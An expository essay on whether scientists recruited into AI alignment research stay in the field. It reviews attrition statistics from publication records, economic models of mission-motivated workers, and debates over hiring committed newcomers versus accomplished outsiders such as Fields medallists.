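# Predicting whether recruited scientists will keep working on a new field's problems

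## What it means for a scientist to stay in a field

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The field is young, and most people able to do the work trained for something else, often machine learning or physics. Groups that hire alignment researchers therefore repeatedly have to choose between an applicant with a strong record in another field who has never worked on alignment and a weaker researcher who has already spent two years on it. They want to know how good each person's work would be and who would still be working on alignment some years later.

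Persistence here means continuing to work on a field's problems, which the sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls problem retention. It does not mean staying in science or with one employer. It is also separate from doing good work, since a scientist can stay in a field for twenty years without finding anything.

Alignment employers have particular reason to worry about whether scientists will stay, because leaving is easy. Capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more capable, draws on much the same skills, and the large AI companies do both kinds of work. Many newcomers also enter alignment research through fellowships, which are mentored training programmes lasting some months, and mentors cannot recover the time they spent on fellows who leave.

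### Four events that look alike

When people say a researcher has "left", they may mean that the person dropped the topic, gave up science, or changed employer. A researcher can also keep using the field's name while gradually moving to different problems, which is harder to notice.

An alignment researcher who moves to the pretraining team at the same AI company has left the topic, even though their employer and most of their colleagues stay the same and a staff list would show no departure. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and improving it makes the model more able. The case is harder to classify if the new job is to filter the pretraining data so that the model picks up fewer harmful habits. That is arguably still alignment research, and only the purpose of the work can settle the question. Some scientists who seem to have left a topic also return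 to it later. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* traced prolific scientists through the clusters of related papers they had written, and found that the number of major topics in a career has hardly changed over a century, but that scientists now switch between their topics more often.

People can disagree even about whether someone has left science. Shane Hanlon, who went from research into policy and then into science communication, disputed that description in *Scientists who leave academia aren’t dropouts. They’re scientists* (2018), a piece for the American Geophysical Union. Hanlon had stopped doing research but still felt like a scientist. An alignment researcher who joins a government office to design tests for dangerous AI behaviour is in a similar position. Anyone counting papers will record that move as a loss, though a funder who cares whether the problem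 gets solved might not.

Scientists who change employers can seem to have left a field when they are still working on its problems. A university researcher who takes an alignment problem to a company that keeps its results private will stop appearing in journals while continuing the same work. In biomedicine, *From goal to outcome* followed 654 people for ten years after their doctorates. Of the 418 who were in academic research one year out, 246 (59%) had moved to another type of career by year ten, yet 53% of the whole group still had research careers of some kind at that point. These figures describe jobs and don't show whether anyone was still working on the problem they started with.

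Drift is the hardest of the four to see. Suppose a company hires six people to find out how to detect deception by AI models. Over four years, customer complaints take up more of the team's time, until nearly all of its work is getting a commercial assistant to follow formatting instructions. The team is still called the alignment team, and the name is defensible because following instructions falls within the definition, but nobody is working on deception any more. Someone who searched for papers with "alignment" in the title would count all six as having stayed. Fellowship retention figures can be wrong in the same way, because they tend to be based on alumni's jobs.

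### Measuring persistence from publications

Publication records have obvious faults, but they cover whole disciplines over decades, and fields as small as cochlear implant research. The simplest measure is the contribution span, the years between a researcher's first and last known publication in a field. Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, add one to the difference, so someone who published in a single year has a span of one year instead of zero. The other basic measure is the exit rate, or hazard rate, which is the share of researchers still in a field who leave it in a given year.

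Both measures are limited because people who are still active have no known end date. Statisticians call their records right-censored. A researcher who entered in 2022 and published again last month has a span of a few years so far. Treating that span as final would understate how long researchers stay, just as averaging the ages of living people would understate life expectancy.

In an invented example, ten researchers entered a field in different years, and the records stop at the end of 2025. Five have stopped publishing in the field, two of them after one year and the others after two, three and five years. The other five published too recently for anyone to conclude that they have left, and have so far spent two, three, five, eight and twelve years in the field.

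| Span in years | Researchers followed this far | Left at this span | Still active, with this span so far | Exit rate | Estimated share staying longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 17% | 58% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 44% |

Each exit rate is the number of scientists who left at that span, *d*, divided by the number followed that far, *n*. The last column is the product of the shares who stayed, 1 − *d*/*n*, at every step up to that point. For example, 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.833 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44. This product is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard tool for such data. Active researchers count in *n* for as long as the records follow them and are never counted as departures.

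Shortcuts give badly wrong estimates for the same ten people. Treating everyone's latest paper as their last implies that 20% stay beyond five years. Leaving out the five active researchers gives zero, and counting all five as stayers gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that people who are still active will leave at the rates seen among those followed for longer. That assumption is less reliable in a fast-growing field, where most members arrived recently and the long spans all belong to a few pioneers who may have been unusual.

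Measuring who stays also requires a cutoff for how long scientists can go without publishing before they count as having left. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, had records up to 2022 and counted scientists as gone only if their last publication dated from 2018 or earlier. Scientists can still return after a long gap. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* gives the example of a scholar who earned a doctorate in 1990 and last published in 1995, but whose publication career would grow from five years to 27 if they published again in 2017. Such returns are uncommon. Fujiwara (2026), in *Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996–2025*, found that authors returning after more than five years away made up about 2% of active authors in an average year.

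### How long scientists usually stay

*Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship*, published in 1975 by Price and Gürsey of Yale, presented what they called the actuarial statistics of science. They took every author whose name fell between Pah and Palecek in worldwide indexes of the scientific literature for 1964 to 1970. These 506 people represented a little over a million authors. Of the 506, 281 appeared in only one year, and 19 appeared in all seven.

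Price and Gürsey used these counts to model who publishes in a given year. Out of every hundred authors, 33 are newcomers, of whom 22 are transients, who never publish again, and 11 are recruits, who do. The other 67 have published before. About four of them are terminators, who stop after that year, and the rest are continuants, who will publish again. A typical continuant has a two-in-three chance of publishing in any given year, so a single year's index misses many active scientists. If that chance were the same for everyone, only about six of the 96 authors recorded in 1964 would have appeared in all seven years, but 19 did. Price and Gürsey concluded that about a fifth of those publishing belong to a core that publishes every year.

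On this model, two thirds of newcomers are transients. That fraction is uncertain because it depends on an assumed termination rate of 4% a year, for which Price and Gürsey admitted they had no data. Their first estimate, taken more directly from the 1967 counts, was 56%. On either estimate, most newcomers did not last. The indexes covered every field of science, so these people had not simply changed subject. A single field loses both its transients and the people who move to other fields, so its losses should be heavier.

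Price and Gürsey also found that the longer somebody has been publishing, the less likely they are to leave. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, found the same pattern in some 15 million author records for 1996 to 2011. About 29% of authors starting or resuming publication published again the next year, compared with about 92% of those with an unbroken run of some fourteen years. Fewer than 1% of all authors published in every one of the sixteen years, but they co-wrote 87% of the papers with more than a thousand citations, partly because they wrote so much. The retention figures understate how many people stay, because a single skipped year ends a run and the database sometimes splits one person's papers between two records, but the pattern is clear enough. The applicant with two years in alignment should therefore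 be compared with others who have lasted two years. The outsider is closer to the newcomers, who leave at much higher rates early on, although an established scientist from another field is hardly the same as a student with a first paper.

The best-known modern figures come from *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018). Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh followed authors in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century and measured how long half of each entering cohort took to leave the field. This half-life fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five in the 2010s. Over the same period, the share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors, without ever leading a publication, rose from 25% to 60%. The study covered 71,164 astronomers, 20,704 ecologists and 17,646 roboticists, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists”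 on Research Teams*. In astronomy alone, the half-life fell from 37 years to five by 2007, according to *Opportunities and Outcomes for Postdocs in Canada* (Ngo, Kirk and colleagues, 2019).

Milojević and colleagues tracked scientists through their papers in a discipline's principal journals. As Taylor explains in *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*, they dated a scientist's entry from the first such paper and could not tell where people went when the papers stopped. An ecologist who began publishing only in public health journals would look the same as one who had gone to work in a bank. The study tracked neither jobs nor nationality, though Taylor's headline referred to jobs and Times Higher Education's *Half of US scientists drop out of academia within five years* (2018) described Americans leaving universities. Hanlon's complaint for AGU was about this study, which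 labelled anyone whose papers stopped within ten years of the first a "junior dropout".

Sidelmann and Grimstrup raised a more technical objection, that the number of journals has grown enormously, so a fixed list of principal journals covers a shrinking share of what scientists publish and may make careers look shorter than they are. Their own study of 30,149 theoretical physicists counted all of each person's publications, in any subject, and still found the decline, though it was less steep. In many cohorts that started in the 1950s and 1960s, more than 90% of physicists were still publishing after twelve years, compared with under 50% in some cohorts from the 2000s. Because these figures include publications in any subject, the share still working on the original physics must be lower. Kwiek and Szymula, who also counted publications in any subject, found that about a third of the scientists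 who started in 2000 had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten.

The half-life is ten years for publishing anything and five for publishing in a field's main journals, which is roughly what one would expect if many people leave their field without leaving science. The samples differ in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. The five-year figure is probably the better guide for a recruit to a new field, but even it may overstate how long recruits stay, because Sidelmann and Grimstrup, following Milojević and colleagues, left out authors who appeared in only one year. Such authors are numerous. They made up 46% of Fujiwara's records of astronomers at Japanese institutions, and the median exit rate for that whole community was 19% a year, though some of those exits were astronomers who had taken a post abroad.

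### Predicting who stays and causing people to stay

Price and Gürsey compared their results to life insurance tables, which are useful for a population but "statistical rather than causal" for any one person. An insurer can price a policy without knowing what the customer will die of. Similarly, a hiring group that only has to choose between applicants can use any sign that correlates with staying. But if the group wants to make people stay longer, by offering permanent posts or running a fellowship, it needs to know what causes them to stay.

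Predicting which scientists will have long careers has proved difficult. Milojević and colleagues found statistical links between early productivity and a long career, but nothing about a scientist's early papers, citations or collaborators reliably predicted who would last. Sidelmann and Grimstrup found that productivity and collaboration had become reliable predictors among more recent physicists. However, they measured "early" rates over a scientist's first twelve years, or the whole career if it was shorter, and judged survival at the same twelve-year point. They therefore used much more of a career record than an employer sees in an application.

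Scientists' devotion to their subjects is unlikely to have fallen sevenfold in fifty years, so the collapse in half-lives suggests that persistence depends on more than character. Over that time universities awarded many more doctorates without creating enough academic posts to match, and publication records don't distinguish people who left because a contract ran out from those who got bored. *Gender and the Career Outcomes of PhD Astronomers in the United States* (2019) partly addresses this by analysing finding a long-term post in astronomy and leaving for another career as separate events, since someone on a temporary contract has done neither. Alignment recruits will also stay longer if jobs are available.

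The falling exit rate also has two possible explanations, and publication counts are consistent with both. One is that the scientists most likely to leave do so early. Suppose that half of a hundred newcomers leave at a rate of 50% a year and the other half at 10%. Thirty leave in the first year and seventeen of the remaining seventy leave in the second, so the exit rate falls from 30% to 24% even though nobody has grown more attached to the field. The other explanation is that spending time in a field makes people more likely to stay, because they build up skills and friendships that would be worth less elsewhere.

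The difference affects which of the two applicants the group should hire. If sorting explains most of the pattern, the person with two years in alignment is more likely to stay, and giving the outsider two years of alignment work would not produce the same attachment. If time in the field itself makes people stay, those two years would produce it, and the group could reasonably hire the stronger researcher and focus on keeping that person through the first two years.

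## The case for hiring people already committed to the problem

Many employers in AI safety, the wider field around alignment that includes policy work and the testing of AI models, want to know that applicants care about the problem before hiring them. BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI risk, asked hiring managers at more than ten of these employers what they needed. The managers were struggling to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks. Few applicants have five years in the field, so the managers would accept a strong record from elsewhere. But applicants also had to explain why the work mattered to them, and had ideally "made career choices that reflect that conviction". BlueDot has an interest in this finding because it offers a free 30-hour course that it says employers regard as a strong sign of motivation.

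Topical commitment here means evidence, given before hiring, that a person has chosen to work on this field's problems even though it meant giving something up. Some people would give it more weight than raw ability, which is general research or technical skill shown on any topic. They argue that committed people are less likely to leave for capabilities jobs, which pay more for the same skills. They add that nobody can closely supervise open-ended research, so the work depends on the researcher's own motivation. Finally, someone who already knows the field has a shorter ramp-up time, the time a newcomer needs before producing useful work. The first argument is about persistence, and the other two are about how much good work a person does, however long they stay.

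### Who leaves, and why

A commenter called DW11 made the prediction about staying in a reply to Marais (2026), *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a forum post by a web designer who had spent six months volunteering and taking courses to get into the field. DW11 distinguished understanding an organisation's work from believing in it. They understood the product at their own job, which had nothing to do with AI, but didn't think much of it and would probably leave for something better. By contrast, they argued, a long history in AI safety circles predicts that someone "won't just jump to a better paying job". DW11 gave no figures. The prediction fits the falling exit rates in other sciences, though sorting alone could explain those rates.

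DW11 had also seen people worry that MATS, an alignment fellowship, was training very able people who would take their skills to xAI, a company that builds advanced AI models. The worry applies mainly to technical researchers. As DW11 pointed out, a web designer or HR manager is unlikely to end up doing capabilities work, so it is odd to demand the same proof of commitment from them.

When someone leaves, the harm can go beyond the need to replace them. In 2025 three people left Epoch AI, a forecasting group that had received about $9 million from a funder concerned about AI risk, and founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate jobs. Chris Leong responded that it is "myopic to only consider what happens whilst they're working for you", because hiring people also gives them power to use elsewhere. The Mechanize founders had conviction, but one of them answered critics by arguing that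 faster AI development was probably good for the world. An interview that tested for dedication would not have revealed this disagreement, and only asking what they wanted to happen could have done so.

Strong commitment to a problem can also lead people to quit their jobs. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). He stayed in the field. The field may have lost a researcher in February 2026, when someone at Anthropic resigned partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). A group that hires for commitment should expect its recruits to be more loyal to the problem than to the group, particularly if the group's priorities change.

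Commitment that depends on other people's approval may be fragile. Suppose a physicist moves into alignment because friends and admired researchers think it is the most important thing to do. If those people later decide that the physicist's chosen problem is a distraction, the physicist loses that reason to work on it. Moving to a company where most colleagues do capabilities work could have a similar effect. Friendships also keep people in a field, and for prediction it doesn't matter whether someone stays from conviction or from loyalty, as long as the friends stay too. Better evidence of lasting commitment would be that the applicant once kept working on a problem after it had gone out of fashion, as the pioneers of neural networks did.

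### How much pay pulls people away

The employers BlueDot described had fewer than fifty staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. In August 2026, Anthropic, which does both alignment and capabilities work, was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Its employees also stood to gain a great deal from its planned stock-market listing.

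But some nonprofits now pay on a similar scale, at least in salary. METR, which tests the abilities and risks of new AI models, advertised jobs at up to $503,000 and was still short of people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money it needed to grow but was held back by a shortage of talent. Pay also differs more between employers than between topics. A researcher who moves from alignment to pretraining at the same company may not earn more, in which case pay can't explain the move.

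Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission" with its enormous offers, and that nobody could buy it (Fortune, 2025). The same article reported an 80% retention rate at Anthropic for employees hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures measure whether people stay with an employer, so Leike's move would count as a loss. They are also weak evidence about loyalty, because Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is only two percentage points.

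### When nobody can check the work

A manager can see that an alignment researcher came to work and ran some experiments, but it is much harder to tell whether the researcher chose the experiment most likely to expose a flaw in their own idea, or dropped a promising line of work because it had become tedious. Economists have studied the same difficulty in schools and nonprofits. Besley and Ghatak (2005) argued in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* that organisations need weaker financial incentives when they hire people who share their mission.

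In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, is the probability of success, and it reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, and it cannot fine the worker for failure because the worker has no savings, so it offers a bonus, *b*, for success. Success is worth π to the employer. The worker also values success for its own sake, by an amount θ, which represents the worker's motivation.

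The worker therefore gains *b* + θ from success. The effort that maximises *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2 is *e* = *b* + θ, so a dollar's worth of motivation produces as much effort as a dollar of bonus, but the employer doesn't have to pay for the motivation. The employer keeps π − *b* with probability *b* + θ, so its expected profit is the product of these two quantities. They add to π + θ whatever the bonus, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives *b* = (π − θ)/2. If the worker values success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

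Suppose one unit is $1 million, success is worth $600,000 to an alignment group, and the group pays no fixed wage. It can hire someone who doesn't care about alignment or someone who values success at $200,000. In the lower half of the table, each worker could instead take a capabilities job worth $125,000 to them, after accounting for the effort it would take.

| Worker | Rival offer | Bonus for success | Chance of success | Group's expected gain after the bonus |
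|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | None | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 |
| Committed | None | $200,000 | 40% | $160,000 |
| Uncommitted | $125,000 | $500,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| Committed | $125,000 | $300,000 | 50% | $150,000 |

Without a rival offer, the committed worker succeeds more often for a smaller bonus. With one, the group has to raise the bonus until its job is as attractive as the capabilities job. Both workers then make the same effort, but the committed worker's bonus is $200,000 smaller. The group would lose money by hiring the uncommitted worker once the rival offer is worth more than $180,000, but it could afford the committed worker against offers worth up to $320,000. As capabilities employers compete harder, the committed worker's advantage therefore lies less in effort and more in being affordable.

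Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can tell whether the project succeeded. In alignment research that may stay unclear for years, and a group can't pay a bonus for a result it can't recognise. With no bonus and no rival offer, effort equals θ, so the committed worker succeeds 20% of the time and the uncommitted one never does. The gap between real researchers is smaller, because curiosity and professional pride also make people work hard, and a good scientist from another field may have plenty of both. The model also treats all workers as equally able, so it gives no guidance on how much ability a group should give up for commitment.

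### What scientists charge for giving up their topics

An alignment group could hire uncommitted scientists and tell them what to work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, explain why this costs more than letting scientists choose. They assume that scientists value choosing how to pursue an idea. A scientist who always has that choice will work for *R*, the amount they could earn in another occupation. If they have to follow the line of work they like less, they lose the equivalent of *z* in pay. With probability α, the employer needs the line they prefer, and they lose nothing by giving up control. A company that keeps control must therefore pay *R* + (1 − α)*z*, while a university, which leaves the choice to the scientist, pays only *R*.

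Aghion and colleagues use the example of scientists who cost $200,000 a year in the private sector and $100,000 in academia. The formula produces that gap if, for instance, *z* is $200,000 and α is one half. For a scientist who would choose the employer's problem nine times in ten, the premium falls from $100,000 to $20,000. If the employer instead leaves that scientist free to choose, they will work on its problem 90% of the time rather than half the time. This stretches the model, which assumes that scientists share the same preferences and that nobody knows those preferences until the scientists have seen the idea. Still, years of choosing to work on alignment are reasonable evidence of a high α.

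In the simplest version of the model, control is worth paying for when the chance of success multiplied by its value exceeds the premium *z*. Aghion and colleagues conclude that freedom suits early research, where any payoff is remote, and control suits the later stages. Much alignment research is early in this sense, which favours hiring people who will choose to work on the right problem and leaving them free to do so. But somebody who thinks solving alignment is worth trillions of dollars could draw the opposite conclusion, because the premium is tiny by comparison. They would hire the best scientists and direct them, which works only if a manager knows what the scientists should be doing.

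The best evidence that scientists will accept lower salaries for freedom comes from Scott Stern's 2004 study of job offers to biologists with new PhDs. Stern compared different offers to the same person, which controls for differences in ability. Jobs that gave scientists some freedom to pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish paid less. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. They add that this figure reflects only people willing to consider both kinds of job, so it excludes scientists who would refuse to give up their freedom at any salary.

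Stern measured pay at the time of hiring, so the study doesn't show who stayed or who did good work. A scientist who accepts less money in order to choose their own topic also may not care about alignment in particular, and may later choose a different topic. The finding is more useful for deciding what a nonprofit should offer recruits than for predicting who will stay. OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and a former OpenAI employee thought the review process affected which projects people would take on. A nonprofit can let its researchers publish at little cost, which gives it an advantage over these companies.

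### Knowing the field and caring about it

BlueDot called lack of context the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field. A researcher who has spent two years on deception by AI models should already know which tests have failed and why. How much time this saves depends on the job. DW11 thought a grantmaker needs to judge whether a technical approach could work, while someone in communications only needs to understand roughly what the organisation does. If a 30-hour course supplies most of what a newcomer lacks, saving training time is a poor reason to prefer insiders, but researchers presumably need much longer.

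Knowledge of the field is also a poor guide to commitment. A capabilities researcher who has followed alignment papers for years might become productive within a month but leave within a year, while a newcomer who cares a great deal may not yet know the vocabulary. An interviewer who listens for familiar terms will prefer the capabilities researcher and may mistake this for a test of motivation.

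### Performing commitment in an interview

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see how motivated a worker is. Real applicants have reason to exaggerate their motivation, especially as pay rises. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Amodei has worried about people joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* pointed out that when every leading company can pay millions, mission is the main thing left to compete on, and nobody can easily verify that a recruit believes in it.

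Anthropic tries to gauge applicants' commitment in a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Another person wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Now that the question is public, anyone can prepare a better answer. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, Fore reported, though there is no evidence that they are mainly rehearsing for the culture interview. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars made sense if it raised a candidate's salary by $200,000.

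Someone pretending to be committed can say the right things as easily as someone who is, so what applicants say can't separate them. A past choice can, if it meant giving up more than a pretender could hope to gain. Someone who turned down an extra $150,000 a year to spend two years on alignment gave up $300,000. That would make no financial sense as a way to get a modestly paid nonprofit job, but it could for someone who expects to earn an extra $200,000 a year at a leading AI company, since they would recover the money in eighteen months. Such sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of commitment at the employers that pay most. They are stronger evidence when the applicant made them before anyone expected alignment experience to lead to such salaries.

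An employer also needs to know what the applicant turned down. Two years on low pay is no sacrifice for someone who had no better offer, and weaker researchers are more likely to have had none. Stern's method suggests asking about the other offers the applicant held at the time. Family money can also make low pay less of a sacrifice. Someone replying to Marais asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Even a real sacrifice shows only that someone cared when they made it, and whether measures of motivation predict later behaviour is an empirical question.

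### Hiring people who agree

Selecting for shared belief shrinks the pool of applicants and can make an organisation slow to change direction, as Besley and Ghatak recognised. Suppose the alignment group in the earlier example, with no rival offers to meet, considers a new research direction that would raise the value of success from $600,000 to $700,000. Its staff believe in the old direction, and their stake in success would fall from $200,000 to $50,000 under the new one. The group's expected gain would drop from $160,000 to about $141,000, so it stays with the old direction. A group of uncommitted workers would switch, because its expected gain would rise from $90,000 to $122,500. This is a serious drawback in a field where new AI models can quickly make a line of research obsolete.

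Shared belief can also weaken criticism. After the Mechanize founders left Epoch, one critic of Leong's position asked how a forecasting group could do good work if it hired only people who already expected human-level AI soon. Leong replied that this was not the proposal, and had earlier said that forecasting groups benefit from a range of views. Another commenter pointed out that people can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, or expect it to develop slowly, and still not want to speed it up. An employer can therefore ask applicants what they would do with the knowledge they gained, without judging them on their forecasts.

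Leong even allowed that an employer might want to empower someone "diligent, honest, wise and responsible" whose views were in many ways the opposite of its own. This is a large concession, because a scientist who has never worked on alignment could fit that description as well as anyone.

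## The case for hiring the ablest people, whatever they worked on before

Some people who recruit for alignment would choose the outsider. They think a few exceptional researchers produce most of what matters in any science, and that someone exceptional at mathematics or machine learning can learn a new subject quickly. They expect recruits to become interested in alignment by working on it, especially if the work brings money and recognition. They also point out that few people are already committed to the problem, so a group that recruits only them ignores most of the world's best scientists. Only the claim about interest is a prediction about persistence, since the rest of the argument concerns how much good work people do.

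Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship, has reported that many of its mentors care mainly about whether applicants can do research, usually in machine learning, and much less about whether they know the field's debates over strategy. Many of these mentors think newcomers can learn on the job which problems matter. A critic who hires for another organisation agreed that people often can, but was very pessimistic about recruiting anyone who didn't seem to care about catastrophic risks from AI. The mentors' preference is only modest evidence for hiring on ability, because a mentor who needs a project finished within a few months has less reason than a funder to ask what the fellow will be working on in five years.

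### A few people produce most of the work

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred people who wrote one paper, about 25 wrote two and one wrote ten. If the most prolific author has a hundred papers, the rule implies that the 6% of authors with ten or more write about 45% of all papers. Ioannidis and colleagues found that most highly cited work also comes from a small core of authors who publish every year.

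Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory, based its plans on a similar belief. Its founders wanted to bring together "the small number of people best placed to do this work". They thought a shortage of experienced researchers was limiting how much money funders could usefully spend, and they did not plan to hire people who still needed much mentoring. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Murfet is the sort of able outsider this view favours, though giving up tenure was also a very clear sign of commitment.

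Differences in scientists' output may overstate differences in their ability. An early success brings grants, students and collaborators, all of which help produce the next success. People who stay in a field for decades also have more time to write papers, so some of the difference in output comes from persistence.

Differences in ability help an employer only if it can predict them. Suppose that each standard deviation of talent for alignment multiplies a researcher's output by *e*, or about 2.7, and that a scientist's record in another field has a correlation of *r* with this talent. If talent and record both follow a bell curve, a scientist whose record is *x* standard deviations above average will produce *e*^(*rx*) times as much, on average, as one with an average record. For a scientist two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, the advantage is 7.4-fold if the record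 predicts talent perfectly, 2.7-fold if *r* is 0.5, and 1.5-fold if *r* is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for hiring famous outsiders depends as much on *r* as on how unequal scientists are. Scientists do seem to lose some of their advantage when they move far from their earlier work.

### Interest can follow the work

One early contributor to alignment discussions on the forum LessWrong admitted that they started mainly to get attention there. They concluded that the field should offer ordinary incentives, such as feedback, publication, citations and money, and worry less about newcomers' motives. If someone began in the wrong direction, funders could steer them back.

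Another contributor replied that prestige attracts people who would rather redefine a field than solve its hardest problems. "AI safety" might come to mean making self-driving cars more reliable, which is easier to get credit for. The first contributor answered that alignment research is unusually easy to check, easier even than a builder's work on a house. This is true of proofs but much less true of research directions, since a reader can confirm that a theorem is correct without knowing whether it will ever apply to a real AI system. Newcomers who work for recognition will therefore tend to choose problems whose solutions others can recognise.

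An academic who wanted the field to recruit aggressively in universities similarly expected colleagues to take up alignment because it was interesting or likely to bring status, and to gravitate towards work that also helps capabilities. The academic still considered this better than having the same people write capabilities papers. These recruits might look persistent by publication count, but an employer who wanted research on deception could be disappointed.

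A good researcher can become absorbed in a problem someone else chose. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, arrived at graduate school hoping to avoid analytic number theory, his least favourite topic. His adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a problem in it anyway. Tsimerman solved it, and the paper they wrote together gave him confidence that he could do research. But he later worked in several other areas, and told the magazine that when you are close up to a mathematical problem, "you just want to win". Someone with that motive may do excellent work on alignment and then leave when a better problem comes along.

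People can also become concerned about AI after they encounter the field. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post from summer 2026, a mathematician estimates having persuaded about twenty personal acquaintances, through conversation, that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%. The mathematician doubts that this would work on strangers, because the conversations relied on trust. Someone who is persuaded of the risk may also still be far from willing to spend a career on it.

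### Finding people in mid-career

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, reported estimates that about 1,100 to a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, and compared this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. The post argued that alignment groups should approach people with strong records instead of waiting for applications, because a fellowship asks an established professional to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no guarantee of work afterwards.

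The post modelled its proposal on Praxis, an event for champion debaters. The organisers picked people from a decade of competition results, sent them some reading, and invited them to two days of talks. They then helped those who were interested apply for jobs. The post proposed doing the same for mathematicians and physicists, with grants to cover the move into the field. It suggested that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach experienced people enough about AI safety.

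That might be enough for the communications, operations and management jobs the post mainly addressed, where a recruit would be doing familiar work for a new employer. It is much less likely to be enough for a physicist who has to choose research problems. For the same reason, the post's argument that a past record gives high confidence in future work is strongest for jobs that barely change.

One person who replied thought filters for commitment were underrated, and doubted that the organisers could know who was committed before a workshop. They accepted that some people with families can't take an unpaid risk, however much they care. They also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy, which is a danger of hiring for an ability that isn't quite the one the job needs.

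### Recruiting famous mathematicians

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Greg Colbourn (2023) suggested paying people such as Fields medallists around $5 million to work on alignment for a year. The contracts could be as short as three months and the sums as large as $1 billion. Leading alignment researchers would choose a "dream team", and a prestigious university would lend its name. Colbourn thought money could attract even scientists who care little for luxury, since they could spend it on scholarships or institutes of their own.

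Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, had already rejected the idea of paying what he called "legible geniuses" from other fields. A mathematician soon learns whether a proof is correct, and Yudkowsky doubted that people who excel with such quick feedback would do equally well without it. He also expected that they would not know where the real difficulties lay, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn conceded that this might be true but wanted someone to test it. Having existing experts choose the recruits would partly solve the funders' problem, but it would not help the funders judge the work afterwards.

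The precedents Colbourn collected are mixed. Huawei hired four Fields medallists, but they kept working on subjects close to their earlier research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that it would take an absorbing technical problem to draw him into alignment. He joined after Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made him a serious offer. Aaronson had known about alignment for years and agreed because someone asked, which suggests that at least some able people are easier to recruit than you would guess from their silence.

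By 2026 leading mathematicians were moving to AI companies without any such scheme. After winning the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) quoted a machine learning professor who compared the move to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman believes his skills will transfer, because mathematicians could help prove that complex systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways.

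His career gives some support to the idea that ability transfers. He looks for areas where he has tools that the established researchers lack. In 2018, he and two colleagues proved a conjecture of Phillip Griffiths by applying methods from number theory to geometric spaces. "He can learn anything," Sarnak told Quanta Magazine. But all these moves were within mathematics, where a proof settles whether the newcomer was right, so they don't answer Yudkowsky's objection.

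Tsimerman's case is a poor test of whether money can bring in uncommitted people, because in the year before his move he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. It is also too early to say whether he will stay. Notes for an interview on the podcast TOE describe him as leaving academia "temporarily".

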